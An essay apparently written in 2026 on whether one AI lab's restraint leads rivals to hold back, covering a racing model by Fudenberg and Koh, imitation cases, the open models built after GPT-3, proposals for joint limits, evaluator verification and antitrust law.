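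Rivals may hear of a lab's general policy on publication, such as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo, but they can't tell whether the lab is withholding a discovery or has found nothing. An agreement not to publish would be easy to police, since any breach would be a public paper, but no lab could get credit for keeping it.

Trusting a lab's promise to hold back on training depends on having outsiders inside the lab who can check it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every leading lab give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a set of figures for labs to publish, including how they divide their computing power, which would show that a lab had halted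 training if it reported them honestly.

A rival would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, since a lab may keep them from publishing what they saw, as Anthropic did with METR. METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an insider may not be sure what is going on. METR also found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which gave rivals little reason to believe it was slowing down.

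### Racing when both firms would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two firms to explain why rivals who would all like to stop may carry on.

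Each firm's technology improves at the same steady speed until the firm stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Its profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The rate of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's level, and it never falls as that level rises. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

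Carrying on a moment longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it risks losing all of them. Write *x* for the firm's own level, *y* for its rival's, π for its profit and λ for the rate of disaster. A firm whose rival has stopped gains by going on as long as

∂ log π(*x*, *y*) / ∂*x* > λ(*x*)

When the danger is small compared with the profit from further progress, each firm races even if the other holds back. Restraint can spread only once the danger has grown enough that each firm would stop if the other did.

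If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has an upper limit, which is the level at which neither of two equally advanced firms would gain from another step, even if its rival stood still. If one firm stops once both have reached this level, the other stops too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Stopping therefore ends the danger for both, whereas if the first firm raced on, the danger would continue and its rival would keep advancing. So neither firm passes the limit, but the race goes at least as far as a firm without a competitor would have taken it.

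In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firm with the better technology wins a larger share of the market. The upper limit is then

*limit* = ln((*m* + *s*/2) / λ₀) / *k*

Here *m* is how fast a firm's market grows as its technology improves, *s* is how strongly customers favour the better product, λ₀ is the initial rate of disaster and *k* is how fast that rate grows. With *m* = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and *k* = 0.4, the limit is about 1.0 if customers don't care which product is better (*s* = 0) and about 3.5 if *s* = 1. Firms can race until the disaster rate reaches 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A firm whose rival never started would stop at about 1.9.

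Slow news changes the outcome. If a firm stops first, it stands still while its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. With a long enough delay, stopping first isn't worth it, so each firm races because the other does. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own plan, and it is certain to end in disaster. (There are other equilibria in which both firms stop.) In the simplest version of the model, where the rate of disaster is constant, endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

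*longest safe delay* = (λ − *a* + *b*) / (*r* × *a*)

where *a* is what a firm gains from its own progress, *b* is what it loses from its rival's, and *r* is how heavily it discounts the future. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with λ = 1, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, which gives a delay of 15. As disasters strike after one unit of time on average in this example, news could take 15 times as long as the disaster. That sounds undemanding, but it reflects how dangerous the imagined technology is. With less danger, news has to travel faster.

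Faster news also tempts each firm to wait until it knows the other has stopped before stopping itself. This does limited harm if each firm knows its rival is rational. Both overshoot the upper limit, but when news is fast, the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the delay.

The temptation to keep going matters more when a firm fears that its rival may never stop. Two willing firms could plan to stop on the same date, but each may prefer to go on a little longer until it has proof that the other has stopped. Fast news of a rival's decision undermines this plan, because a firm loses little by waiting for it. Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope that the other follows. Fast news helps here, because a willing rival follows sooner.

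Suppose the numbers are the same and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. Time is again in units of the average wait for a disaster.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Possible outcomes for two willing firms |
|---|---|
| over 2.3 | both stop together, or both race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | both race forever |
| under 0.56 | both stop together, or one stops first and the other follows; endless racing is possible but becomes less likely as news gets faster |

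Better monitoring could therefore end one kind of agreement before the monitoring is good enough to support another kind. Even if firms learn of each other's actions instantly, there is up to a 30% chance that two firms willing to hold back will race forever. If each firm put the chance that its rival was willing below about 5%, both would race no matter how quickly they learned of each other's actions.

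### Which restraints the model fits

The model best describes a permanent halt to training and research, because it assumes that the danger comes from developing a technology, not from selling or copying it, and that a firm that stops can't resume. Anthropic's six-week postponement and OpenAI's September pause were both temporary. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts for future work. Allowing restarts would probably make cooperation harder, since a lab that expects its rival to resume next quarter has less reason to stop too.

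A decision not to deploy fits poorly, because the danger people feared from Mythos Preview was that attackers would use it, and Anthropic could have started selling it at any time. With weights, the release is the irreversible step, and the danger remains after labs stop publishing because people keep their copies. One feature that does carry over is that the most capable release largely determines the danger, since attackers can choose the best open model. Everyone also sees a release immediately, so if the main publishers of weights don't stop together, the reason can't be that they learn of each other's releases too slowly. Keeping a method secret doesn't fit at all, because the lab can still use the method to advance.

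The model also assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. Real labs disagree about this, and a lab that thinks the risk is small will keep racing when another would stop.

### Two cases that look like imitation

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 soon after Mythos Preview, with limits on hacking that it eased for vetted security staff. It may have been responding to similar worries about a similarly dangerous model rather than following Anthropic's example. OpenAI had developed the monitors behind those limits over three earlier releases, so much of the work came before Anthropic's announcement. Nor did it copy Anthropic's main restraint, which was to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public.

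Government pressure offers a different explanation for OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.6 that summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers after finding abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Axios, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview pushed the Trump administration into this gatekeeping role. So Anthropic may have led OpenAI to hold back after all, by prompting the government to act. It's hard to say whether Anthropic's restraint or the news of the model's abilities had this effect, since officials might have been just as alarmed if Mythos Preview had been on open sale.

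Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights looks a little like Project Glasswing, because selected partners got to test the model first. But Z.ai had its own reasons to wait. The model had turned out better at hacking than Z.ai expected, and for two weeks customers had to use Z.ai's own service, which may have helped sales. Brockman's public warning didn't prompt the delay, because it came three days after Z.ai launched the model without weights. If Z.ai was imitating the American labs, it did so only in part, since they keep the weights of their best models closed indefinitely.

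Showing that one lab imitated another requires evidence that it changed its plans because of what the other did. The clearest example from 2026 concerns openness. OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". So labs do sometimes copy each other, at least when the first move is public and responding requires little sacrifice.

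Amodei describes a slower way for responsible practices to spread. Many people join Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because labs compete hard for staff, but Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, and his account includes no example of a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a lab that leads in order to set an example draws its rivals into a faster race.

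### The open models built in reply to GPT-3

Restraint can also provoke others into supplying what a lab withholds. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service, AI21 Labs followed its example with Jurassic-1-Jumbo, as did the Chinese firm Inspur with Yuan 1.0. But three other groups set out to open up access to such models. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, Meta released OPT-175B in May, and BigScience, an international research collaboration, followed with BLOOM.

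Their motives are much better documented than Z.ai's. Meta wrote in its OPT-175B paper that restricted access kept researchers from studying how large models work and from making progress on problems such as bias. BigScience said in its announcement that universities, nonprofits and smaller companies' labs couldn't fully use the models of a few industrial labs, and that it was releasing BLOOM "to change this status quo". Some had motives besides countering restricted access. EleutherAI, for example, also wanted to speed up safety research on the largest models.

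Groups seem to have copied OpenAI or reacted against it depending on what they stood to gain. AI21 Labs sells access to models, so a closed service suited it. Closure put academics and volunteers at a disadvantage, so they built alternatives.

The reaction was slow. GPT-NeoX-20B came 21 months after GPT-3 and had about a ninth as many parameters, and even OPT-175B didn't quite match GPT-3. A reaction this slow can cut short restraint meant to last years, but it will hardly affect restraint meant to last a few months. A lab that only stops training is less likely to provoke such a reaction, because there is no finished model for anyone to resent being denied. Its rivals may still speed up, because they have a chance to take the lead.

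### What a lone pause might set off

Anthropic argued that a lab pausing alone mostly changes which lab is ahead. Supporters of a lone pause reply that this assumes other labs and governments would ignore the pause.

In the strongest version of the case for a unilateral pause, the leading lab stops improving its models for three months, puts its resources into safety research and lets outsiders verify this. It also publicly asks the other labs to join. The pause could reduce the lab's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would be hard to dismiss as publicity. It would also put pressure on Hassabis and others who have said they favour a joint slowdown. It has typically taken a little over three months for another lab to match the leader, so the lab would probably lose most of its lead but remain competitive.

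Governments might respond too. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal information-security office, called for a German AI safety institute. Supporters think holding the model back made the warning more convincing, though the model's hacking ability would have worried a security agency anyway.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops first can show only that it is willing to stop, because both firms already know how great the danger is. In reality, a pause could also change rivals' minds about the danger, if the lab shows them the evidence that led it to stop. If it says only that its safeguards are inadequate, people will guess at other motives, as they did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 without properly explaining why. But evidence detailed enough to convince another lab's engineers might also help them build the dangerous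 system.

Another objection is that a lab can try such a pause only once. If nobody follows, the lab has given up revenue that would have paid for safety research, and it has less influence over whoever takes the lead. Foreign governments might be confused by the pause or see an opportunity in it. A more careful lab would first try every fix it can, then ask competitors privately whether they see the same problem and have bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute review the evidence before it announces anything. This approach seems more likely to work, but the lab would hardly be acting alone by then.

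No past case shows whether one lab's restraint leads others to hold back. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. That shows how little a petition achieves, but it didn't test whether rivals would follow a leading lab that paused first. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to test that either. The break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI's pauses did. Amodei gives the break-in as one of two reasons for wanting slower progress, the other being that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If his response is typical, labs respond more to evidence of danger than to another lab's restraint.

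### The proposals of 2026 for joint limits

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 people soon signed it. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Nolan points out that they didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

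In September, Amodei followed with a three-step plan: the embedded evaluators, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. A limit that froze the labs' positions would suit the leader best, so rivals have some reason to suspect the proposal even if Amodei is sincere.

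OpenAI made its own proposals in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people and for proof of adequate safeguards before each new step. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. The criticism is fair if each lab decides for itself when to loosen a limit, but too harsh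 if someone independent decides.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He was eager to work on shared measures but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 support the first point, since their gains came from post-training.

A joint limit on base models could still cause a far longer delay than one lab's decision to stop improving them. Under a joint limit, no rival can overtake and end the delay, so it keeps growing. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models is 52% of the old speed. At that rate, a capability that was a year away would arrive about 11 months late. The true delay would probably be shorter because, as Kaplan expects, labs would move chips and staff into post-training.

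Labs measure loss in-house, so a limit on loss would be about as hard to check as a halt to training. Amodei's evaluators could check it, and he says a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

### Antitrust law

Even if labs could check on each other, American competition law might stop them from agreeing to pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and a joint pause has the form of an agreement between competitors to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn without considering the reasons for it. Felstead doubts that safety would excuse a pause, because the Supreme Court once rejected a similar defence from engineers who argued that competing on price endangered the public.

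The legal risk depends on how labs arrange the pause. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the lab has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments, notices and checks that would make labs trust a pause would also prove in court that they had an agreement.

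A law requiring labs to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. Without it, the safest legal course is for each lab to watch what the others do and decide on its own. Labs can observe each other's products and weight releases much more easily than their training runs.
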